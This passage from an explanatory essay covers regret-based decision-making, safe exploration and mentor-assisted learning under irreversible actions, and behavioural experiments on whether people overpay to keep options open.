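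The planner may also have made a promise to someone else. Zhang, Singh and Durfee (2017), in *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making*, call such a promise a commitment, although it needn't involve an irreversible action. In their example, an agent can be at home or away and has promised to be at home at the end. Travelling either way takes a step and earns nothing. A familiar action earns 2 at home and 3 away. An unfamiliar action earns 1, 3 or 5 at home and 0, 2 or 4 away, and the agent finds out which by trying it.

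| Policy | Worst regret over 3 steps | Over 7 steps | Over 13 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan that ignores what the agent learns | 3 | 10 | 22 |
| Best policy for one possible set of rewards | 3 | 13 | 31 |
| Smallest possible regret on the next step | 5 | 9 | 21 |
| Plan that uses what the agent learns in its first three steps | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The last policy tries the unfamiliar action in both places and then repeats whichever action earns the most. Its worst case is when both unfamiliar actions earn the least they could. Over T steps, an agent that knew this would leave home at once and return at the end, earning 3(T − 2). The learning agent earns 1 from its test at home, nothing for travelling or for its test away, and then 3 for each of T − 4 steps before returning. Its total is 3T − 11, so its regret is 5 however large T is. Under the other policies, regret keeps growing with T because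 the agent either doesn't learn enough or doesn't use what it learns.

Zhang and colleagues compare the agent with one that knows the rewards and also keeps the promise. The regret of 5 therefore doesn't include the reward lost by keeping the promise. In this worst case, the agent gives up another 3 by going home at the end, because it could have earned that much by staying away for the final step.

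An agent can also make a probabilistic promise, such as having at least an 80% chance of arriving on time. After bad luck on the way, it may have no plan left that offers that chance, so Zhang and colleagues apply the requirement when the agent sets out. If the agent later changes its plan, the new plan must offer at least as high a chance of success as the old one still does.

### More places to look

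In *Pandora's Box Reopened*, Auster and Che (2026) study a person who can pay to open boxes one at a time in search of a prize. She can stop whenever she likes, but has no idea how likely any box is to contain one. Auster and Che use minimax regret to hedge against this ignorance, so their analysis doesn't assume that she feels bad about the options she gives up.

A searcher has one box that costs 2 to open and may contain a prize of 10. If she opens it with probability α, her expected regret is 2α if it is empty and 8(1 − α) if it contains the prize. The two are equal at α = 0.8, where the regret is 1.6. The calculation is the same for an agent in the hub with one open door, since going through gives up 2 for a chance at 10.

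With more boxes, the searcher may also look in the wrong order. Auster and Che prove that there is always a worst case with at most one prize. If several boxes contain prizes, removing all but the one that costs least to reach makes no difference to someone who knew where to look, but it can only hurt the searcher.

Suppose that there are n boxes and that they all cost almost exactly 2 to open. If one of them contains a prize, and she searches in random order, she opens (n + 1)/2 boxes on average and pays about n + 1. This is less than the prize if n is below 9. In that case, as the differences in cost shrink, the probability that she starts searching approaches

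8/(n + 9).

She starts with probability 0.8 if there is one box, 0.67 if there are three and 0.47 if there are eight. With ten or more, the probability approaches 0. In the scenario that stops her, there is certainly a prize but she has no clue where.

The minimax-regret searcher's caution can greatly reduce her gain if the boxes are better than she fears. If each of ten boxes independently had an even chance of containing a prize, someone who opened boxes until she found a prize would gain about 6 on average, while the minimax-regret searcher would gain almost nothing. Extra boxes could never harm someone who maximised expected return.

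The searcher is discouraged because she has no reason to start with one box rather than another. Auster and Che show that she may search more when every box costs more to open, if the costs also differ enough to suggest an order. They suggest that online shops could use recommendations to give shoppers an order too. They prove that adding a box never makes her more likely to start searching, provided that the new box is not the cheapest and the gaps between successive costs don't grow as the boxes get more expensive.

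### When one mistake is permanent

The skier pays at most 9 too much by buying too early. An agent can lose much more by a mistake if it can never leave where it ends up. Suppose a door locks behind anyone who goes through it, and the room beyond gives either 1 on every step or 0 on every step. Staying outside gives 0.5 per step. The agent has T steps and weights them all equally.

The agent's regret is T/2 if it never enters and the room is good, or if it enters at once and the room is bad. If it tosses a fair coin at the start to decide whether to enter, its expected regret is T/4 in both cases. No policy can guarantee a lower expected regret. When the room is equally likely to be good or bad, every policy earns 0.5 per step on average, because the agent learns nothing while it is outside. An agent that knew whether the room was good would average 0.75. Over T steps the difference is T/4,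 which is 25 for a hundred steps and 250,000 for a million.

Now suppose the door opens from the inside. The agent can enter, see the room's reward and leave if it is 0. If leaving takes one step with no reward, the agent loses 1 in total, however large T is.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe a similar choice, which they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. This problem rules out any general guarantee of *no regret*, which in learning theory means that total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so that the average loss per step goes to zero. An agent risks missing Heaven if it avoids an untried action, and ending up in Hell if it tries it.

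Existing guarantees avoid the problem by assuming that agents can recover from mistakes. A well-known example is the guarantee for UCRL2, a learning algorithm that Thomas Jaksch, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer published in 2010. The guarantee depends on the *diameter* D of the decision process, which is the average time the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this takes longest. With S states and A actions, UCRL2's total regret over T steps grows at most in proportion to D × S × √(A × T), apart from logarithmic factors, so its average regret per step shrinks as T grows.

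If a door locks permanently behind the agent, there is no way back, so D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. If the lock instead fails with probability 0.01 at each step, the agent takes about 100 steps on average to get out. An agent that tries the door and finds a bad room loses about 50 in reward while it waits, whether T is a thousand or a million. A mistake that takes a long time to undo can therefore be worth risking if the agent has much longer to benefit from what it learns.

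Some other guarantees assume that somebody regularly returns the agent to the start. Others measure regret only against what the agent could have done in the states it actually reached. Plaut and colleagues object that, by this measure, an agent that enters Hell counts as successful, because no action available there would have been better.

### Exploring only where there is a way back

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel treat the ability to return as a constraint on exploration. Their agent assigns probabilities to the ways the world might work, and it follows only policies that let it get back with at least a chosen probability. Finding the best of these policies is computationally hard, so they search a smaller set that they can prove safe and favour policies that visit unfamiliar states. Their tests included simulated exploration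 of Martian terrain, where a vehicle could get stuck.

An agent that follows this rule and knows that the door locks will never go in. This keeps its options open but doesn't guarantee a high reward. If the room is good, the agent's regret is T/2, twice that of the agent that tosses a coin. Plaut, Zhu and Russell note in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) that Moldovan and Abbeel's method has no regret bound.

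The protection also depends on the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent requires a 90% chance of getting back and thinks the door has a 5% chance of locking, so the rule allows it to enter. If the 5% is accurate, one agent in 20 gets trapped, and if the true risk is much higher, many more do.

### Asking for help

An agent can also ask somebody who knows what is behind the door. Plaut, Zhu and Russell give it a *mentor*, such as a doctor who supervises an AI system. When the agent asks, the mentor shows it what they would do in that situation. The aim is for the agent to avoid catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, almost as well as the mentor does, while asking less and less often.

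The measure of success here is the chance of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe, which is the product of the chances at each step. Small risks can add up to a large one. An agent with a 99.9% chance of surviving each step has only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand. The total risk has to approach zero, whereas an ordinary no-regret guarantee only requires the average risk per step to do so.

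Plaut and colleagues first prove that this is impossible in general. If the number of questions grows more slowly than T, in the worst case the agent's chance of catastrophe approaches certainty, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from the mentor's answer in another. In most sections, the agent never asks and has to guess.

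For example, an agent might take a million steps, divided into 10,000 sections of 100, and be allowed a thousand questions. At least 9,000 sections then get no question, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them, which makes about 450,000 wrong actions. If each adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is roughly 1 in 77,000.

To get a positive result, Plaut and colleagues make two assumptions. One is *local generalisation*, which means that using the mentor's action from a similar situation adds little risk, at most an amount proportional to the distance between the two situations. The other is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is fatal. The impossibility result holds even under the first assumption, so that assumption alone isn't enough.

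The algorithm uses an ordinary learning method to predict what the mentor would do. Before acting on a prediction, the agent looks for a similar situation in which it asked the mentor and saw that same action. It acts if it finds one and asks the mentor otherwise. The learning method limits the number of wrong predictions, and the check limits the harm from each. Together they make the agent's total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, approach zero as T grows.

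The later work by Plaut and colleagues extends this to agents that must also earn reward in an MDP with irreversible actions, infinitely many states and no resets. Under similar assumptions, both regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than T. They believe this may be the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in such an environment.

The agent becomes self-sufficient more slowly when it needs more numbers to describe a situation. If it needs n numbers, the bound on questions over T steps in the underlying method for avoiding catastrophe grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 questions in a million steps if n = 1, but about 534,000 if n = 10. A supervisor who had to answer more than half the time would save little work. These are worst-case limits, so an agent may need to ask much less often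 in practice.

Plaut and colleagues also measure regret against the mentor, who may not know the best policy. If the mentor knows whether the room is good, the agent needs to ask only one question to choose correctly. If the mentor never goes through doors that lock, the agent learns to stay outside and has no regret by this measure, although it may have given up T/2. They cite work by Vanessa Kosoy in which an agent can do better than its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That result requires finitely many states and hypotheses about the world.

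*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers an agent with no mentor that can either follow a given policy or do nothing. Its expected regret can grow more slowly than T when its inputs are independent draws from one distribution. But if every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out where acting would help, and no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T.

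## Do people pay too much to keep options open?

An agent that maximises return gives up reward to keep an option open only if it expects to gain by using that option later. In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) tested whether people are as selective. They recruited players around a university campus for a computer game that paid real money. In the game, doors that a player neglected shrank and finally vanished.

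### The door game

The game has three doors, each leading to a room, and the player has 100 clicks. Clicking on a door opens the room but pays nothing. Each click inside a room pays a few cents, drawn at random from that room's distribution. The player can change rooms at any time, but has to use a click on the new door, so each switch means one fewer payment.

Shin and Ariely randomly assigned players to one of two versions. In one, all three doors stayed available. In the other, every click shrank the doors of the two rooms the player wasn't using by 1/15 of their original width. A single click on a shrinking door restored it to full size, but a door the player ignored for 15 clicks disappeared for the rest of the game.

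In the hub, going through one door closes off the others, whereas here a door closes when the player neglects it. To keep all three open, a player has to spend some time in every room within any 15 clicks. That takes about one switch every seven clicks and gives up about 14% of the payments, much less than the 80% an agent gives up by staying in the hub forever.

The first experiment had 157 players. All three rooms paid 3¢ per click on average and differed only in how much the payments varied, but players had to find this out by playing. They switched rooms 16.7 times on average when doors could vanish and 7.5 times when they couldn't. Players with vanishing doors switched most between clicks 11 and 20, when doors first came close to disappearing. They still switched more than the other players in the last ten clicks, when they had little time left to use the rooms they had kept open.

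Players could expect to earn the most by entering one room and staying there. Compared with that maximum, they earned 14% less when doors could vanish and 8% less when doors couldn't. *People Illogically Keep Options Open, Says MIT Professor Ariely*, an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, puts the loss at 15% and attributes it to players rushing back to reopen doors. The figure is about right, but players lost more than half as much even when no door was in danger. The threat itself reduced earnings from 92% of the maximum to 86%. Counting switches gives a slightly larger effect, since 9.2 extra switches at 3¢ each come to 28¢, or 9% of the 297¢ available.

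Shin and Ariely warn that these losses don't show that anybody behaved irrationally, because players had to switch to learn what the rooms paid. The 14% loss is an informed regret, in the terms used earlier, because it compares the players with somebody who already knew that the rooms were equally good.

### Telling players what the rooms pay

The second experiment gave some players more information about the rooms. Its 105 players each had 50 paid clicks, and the average payment was 6¢ per click in every room. One group got no information, and another had 50 unpaid practice clicks first. Shin and Ariely told a third group that the averages were identical and showed them a graph of the three distributions, but didn't tell them which room had which. For somebody in the third group who wanted only to earn as much as possible, each switch meant losing 6¢ on average.

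The threat of vanishing doors still increased switching, and its effect didn't differ significantly between the groups. This is the paper's best evidence of overpayment, but there were only about 18 players for each combination of information and door type, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Players may also have preferred steady payments or occasional large ones, which would give them a reason to search even among rooms with the same average.

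Players with vanishing doors also took longer to give up on a room. On average, they made their last visit to the first room they abandoned at click 27, compared with click 10 for the other players. They more often left a room, clicked once in another and came straight back, which uses three clicks to collect one payment. But this was rare, happening 0.36 times per player with vanishing doors and 0.07 times per player without.

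The third experiment tested whether players had overlooked the cost of switching. After 100 practice clicks, some of the 86 players had to pay 3¢ for each switch on top of the lost click. Players again switched more when doors could vanish (13.3 times against 5.4). Those who paid the fee switched less than those who didn't (6.7 times against 10.8), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

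The fee raised the cost of a switch from 10¢ to 13¢, because a click in a room paid an average of 10¢ in this experiment, according to Shin and Ariely's list of payoffs. A 38% fall in switching is a fairly strong response to a 30% increase. Shin and Ariely write that the fee doubled the cost, which would make players seem rather insensitive to it, but that would be true only if a click paid 3¢.

### Doors that players could bring back

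Shin and Ariely consider two reasons people might overpay to keep options open: they may enjoy having a choice, or they may dislike losing one. The second is related to *loss aversion*, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Shin and Ariely prefer the term "aversion to loss", meaning a general reluctance to give things up, whether or not there are gains to compare. This reluctance differs from anticipated regret, because a person can dislike seeing a door vanish without expecting to learn that the room behind it was better.

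Their fourth experiment, with 91 players, was designed to separate the two reasons. The rooms now paid 2.5¢, 3¢ and 3.5¢ on average. In three of the five versions, a player could bring back a vanished door by clicking on a box where it had been, for a fee of 0¢, 6¢ or 30¢. That click also took the player into the room, as clicking on the door would have. When restoring a door was free, a vanished door was as useful as an open one, so a player who cared only about flexibility would have had no reason to keep it from vanishing.

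| Version | Average number of switches |
|---|---|
| Doors never vanish | 6.1 |
| Doors vanish permanently | 12.8 |
| Doors vanish, free to restore | 10.4 |
| Doors vanish, 6¢ to restore | 13.0 |
| Doors vanish, 30¢ to restore | 12.1 |

Players who could restore doors for free switched significantly more than players whose doors never vanished. Each switch cost about 3¢, so they gave up an extra 13¢ to keep doors from vanishing, even though they could bring them back for free. The size of the restoration fee made no significant difference to how much players switched. Shin and Ariely conclude that players were mainly avoiding the unpleasantness of losing an option.

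The free version is good evidence that a wish for flexibility isn't the whole explanation. It is weaker evidence for aversion to loss, because a shrinking door might also attract attention or suggest that the experimenters expect players to respond. Shin and Ariely report seeing no effect when they varied how conspicuous the disappearance was in a separate test, which counts against the attention explanation but not the one about experimenters' expectations.

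They also found that players in the second experiment were four times as likely to abandon a room they knew little about before one they knew well, and interpret this as attachment to the familiar room. But a player who gets a few poor payments early in a room will leave and learn little more about it, so the pattern could arise without attachment.

### Rooms that are hard to tell apart

*Foraging for Alternatives* (Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer, 2014) describes the original task as extremely demanding. Players had to estimate each room's average payment from a few random payments. The three doors suggested that some rooms paid better than others, but in the first three experiments all the rooms paid the same on average. In the fourth, rooms with neighbouring averages differed by only 0.5¢, while individual payments typically differed from their room's average by about 1.1¢. After ten clicks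 in each of two such rooms, the better one would still look worse about 16% of the time.

An earlier experiment suggests that this difficulty matters. In *When to Walk Away*, Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009) gave 32 participants nine doors and 300 clicks. For half of the participants, all nine rooms averaged 3 points. For the others, three rooms averaged 1 point, three averaged 3 and three averaged 5. The researchers split each half again between permanent doors and doors that vanished if ignored for 15 clicks, which left eight people in each group.

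Keeping nine vanishing doors open would take more than half of all clicks. When the rooms were equally good, participants typically still had four to six doors at the end, and those with vanishing doors were switching about four times in the last ten clicks. When some rooms were clearly better, participants kept only one to three doors and mostly let the bad ones go. The groups were very small and individuals varied widely, but the difference between equal and unequal rooms is large. Having more doors didn't by itself make people more willing to lose some.

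Ejova and colleagues' benchmark for the equal rooms was to pick one and stay. They didn't calculate an optimal policy for nine unequal rooms, and participants couldn't know that their rooms were equal. In unequal rooms, someone who picked at random and stayed would have earned 3 points per click on average, while someone who found one of the best rooms would have earned 5. Some of the searching that looks wasteful in the equal version was therefore reasonable for people whose rooms might have been unequal.

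### What players expect to happen to a room

Neth and colleagues varied players' expectations about how staying with a slot machine would change its payoffs, though staying actually had no effect. Each of the 63 students visited three simulated casinos, with three slot-machine rooms and 100 clicks in each casino. According to rumours in the instructions, one casino gradually raised a machine's payoffs while a player stayed with it, another gradually lowered them, and the third kept them steady. Some students could always enter every room, while others lost access to a room after 15 clicks without visiting it.

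In the casino with supposedly steady payoffs, the original effect reappeared: the threat of closure raised the average number of switches from 5.5 to 8.9. The effect was considerably larger where students expected payoffs to fall. Someone who believes a machine gets worse with use has good reason to keep at least one other room open, and Neth and colleagues argue that behaviour which looks irrational in the original game may be a sensible adaptation to places where payoffs fall with use.

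They measured learning by the average payoff per paid click. On a scale where the rooms paid 50, 55 and 60 points, an average of 55 meant that a student had learned nothing and 60 meant perfect learning. The threat made no significant difference to this average overall, but it led students to use more clicks on switching. In the steady casino, they made 3.4 extra switches, which left them with about 3.6% fewer paid clicks. Each switch gave up an average of 55 points, so a student who moved from the middle room to the best one needed 11 paid clicks there to make up the loss.

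The adaptive explanation fits less well in the casino where students expected payoffs to rise. Dividing their clicks among several rooms should have seemed a mistake to them, yet they still switched more when rooms threatened to close. Neth and colleagues suggest that students may not have trusted the rumour, or that in real life people can rarely be sure an option won't get worse. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't distinguish them from an aversion to losing options.

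### Payoffs that drift

Ejova and colleagues also point out that many real payoffs change over time, as a farmer's profits change with the climate. It is unwise to pick one room and stay there when payoffs change, but their experiment used fixed payoffs and so didn't test this.

Even a small chance of change can make it worthwhile to keep an option open. Suppose rooms pay 3¢ per click, and the room a player is using might stop paying after click 50. The player can keep one spare door open until then by switching at clicks 15, 29 and 43, which gives up 9¢. If the room stops paying, moving to the spare one earns 147¢ over the remaining clicks. Keeping the spare door open is therefore worthwhile if the chance of failure is above about 6%. If the player knows that the room can't fail, the 9¢ is wasted.

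Navarro, Tran and Baz (2018), in *Aversion to Option Loss in a Restless Bandit Task*, ran experiments in which payoffs could drift. They recruited 400 people online for one experiment and 300 for another. Each person played three rounds of 50 choices among six options. The options' average payoffs started between 20 and 80 points, then stayed fixed, drifted slowly or drifted quickly. For some players, an option vanished if they hadn't chosen it for 15 turns, and a counter showed how long it had left. Every choice earned points, so switching didn't use up a turn. Keeping an option open lost players points only when they chose it over a better one.

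The table shows how often players chose one of the two best options in the last five choices of a round. An option counted as one of the best even if the player had already let it vanish.

| Payoffs | First experiment, options permanent | First experiment, options can vanish | Second experiment, options permanent | Second experiment, options can vanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 96% | 82% | 93% | 82% |
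| Slow drift | 68% | 54% | 75% | 60% |
| Fast drift | 50% | 41% | 70% | 53% |

Navarro and colleagues compared people with a computer model that updates its estimate of each option after every payoff, giving more weight to new evidence when payoffs drift faster. The model chooses each option with a probability equal to the chance that it is currently the best. Its choices closely matched people's when options were permanent. When options could vanish, people had three or four left at the end of a round, while the model usually had one or two.

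This benchmark model falls short of optimal play because it doesn't account for the possibility that options will vanish. It therefore never returns to an option to save it, even when that would be worthwhile. The comparison shows that people change their strategy when options are at risk, but not how much of that change is a mistake. Navarro and colleagues suggest that keeping extra options may be a sensible precaution for people who know they can't plan far ahead.

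The timing of players' choices is harder to defend. A player who wants to save an option while giving up as little reward as possible should usually wait until it is close to vanishing. Instead, players were gradually more drawn to an option as its counter fell, even when it still had more than ten choices left. There were only six options, so they could have chosen each of the other five twice and still had time to save an option with 11 choices left.

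Players adjusted somewhat to how much payoffs changed. In the first experiment, payoffs were capped at 99, and good options often turned bad. Players kept an average of 4.6 options over a round when payoffs were fixed and 5.2 when they drifted quickly. The second experiment had no cap, so one option often pulled far ahead, leaving less reason to keep the others. In that experiment, the number of options players kept showed no clear trend. Players also kept fewer options in later rounds, though still more than the model did.

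### Reaching between two targets

People seem to hedge much better when they reach for something. Haith, Huberdeau and Krakauer (2015), in *Hedging Your Bets*, asked people to move a hand through a target on a screen, starting exactly on the last of four tones. In 30% of trials, the target jumped to a new place shortly before that tone, so people had only a fraction of a second to register the change.

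When the target jumped by 45°, people who had little time to react often set off in a direction between the old and new targets. One typical participant aimed at the old target if the jump came less than 200 milliseconds before the movement and at the new one if it came more than 350 milliseconds before. Between those times, the participant's aim shifted gradually from the old target to the new one. When the target jumped by 135°, the same participant's aim switched abruptly.

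Haith and colleagues argue that in-between movements are useful because they bring the hand closer to both targets while the brain is still working out which is right. Many researchers had explained these movements as an accidental blend of two plans. Moving between the targets brings less benefit when they are far apart. To test their explanation, Haith and colleagues kept the targets 45° apart but put virtual barriers between them, so that an in-between movement would fail. People then switched abruptly, as they had for the larger jumps.

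The experiments were small, with 10, 6 and 8 participants. Haith and colleagues compared the results with a simplified model of optimal movement under uncertainty, broadly similar to the earlier model of an agent moving between two rewards while it gets noisy measurements. The model predicted the change from gradual to abrupt switching. It also predicted that people would adjust fully to large jumps sooner than to small ones, but they didn't. The researchers could reproduce this result only by adding a bias towards the original target afterwards.

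Wong and Haith (2017), in *Motor planning flexibly optimizes performance under uncertainty about task goals*, tested this more directly. They showed 16 people two possible targets and revealed the true one only after the hand had started to move. A slow reach leaves time to correct course, so hedging should help most when people move slowly.

| Initial speed of the hand | Success when aiming between the targets | Success when aiming at one target | Share of reaches aimed between |
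|---|---|---|---|
| Slower (0.2–0.3 metres per second) | 74.5% | 48.3% | 75.6% |
| Faster (0.4–0.5 metres per second) | 34.9% | 44.7% | 15.7% |

The benchmark here is each strategy's success rate among the people who used it. By this measure, the mixture people chose gives about 68% success at slower speeds, compared with 74.5% for always hedging. At faster speeds it gives about 43%, compared with 44.7% for never hedging. People therefore lost little by their choice of strategy. However, these are group averages, and the people who hedged most may also have been the best at it. Some participants never hedged. *Motor Plans under Uncertainty Reflect a Trade-Off between Maximizing Reward and Success* links differences in hedging to how strongly a person seeks risk and reward.

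### Why people hedge well in some tasks

The tasks differ in whether useful information was still coming, whether payoffs could change, and what people knew about either.

| Experiment | Useful information still to come? | Could payoffs change? | What people knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and Ariely, equal averages disclosed | Little | No | The averages were equal | Switched more when doors could vanish |
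| Ejova and colleagues, unequal rooms | Yes | No | Nothing in advance | Dropped most of the bad rooms |
| Neth and colleagues, payoffs rumoured to fall | Yes | No | A false rumour that they would | Switched much more when rooms could close |
| Navarro and colleagues, drifting payoffs | Yes | Yes | What they noticed while playing | Kept more options than the model |
| Wong and Haith | Yes, during every reach | No | The true target would soon appear | Hedged mostly when it helped |

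The first row gives the strongest evidence that people overpay, because players who knew that the averages were equal had little to learn by switching. The version with free restoration also supports this conclusion, because players could learn which room was best without needing to protect a door.

In the other door games, players seem to overpay partly because they are judged on facts that only the experimenters knew. A player who has seen steady payoffs for 20 clicks can't rule out a change at click 60. Navarro and colleagues varied whether payoffs drifted, but the instructions they describe didn't say whether to expect drift. Neth and colleagues told students what to expect, but the information was false. An experiment that varied the drift and told players the truth about it could show how much of the extra switching comes from uncertainty about drift.

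People in the reaching experiments also had far more practice. Participants in the first experiment by Haith and colleagues made about 2,000 reaches and learned after each one whether it had succeeded. Someone who plays the door game once never learns what would have happened if they had let a door close.
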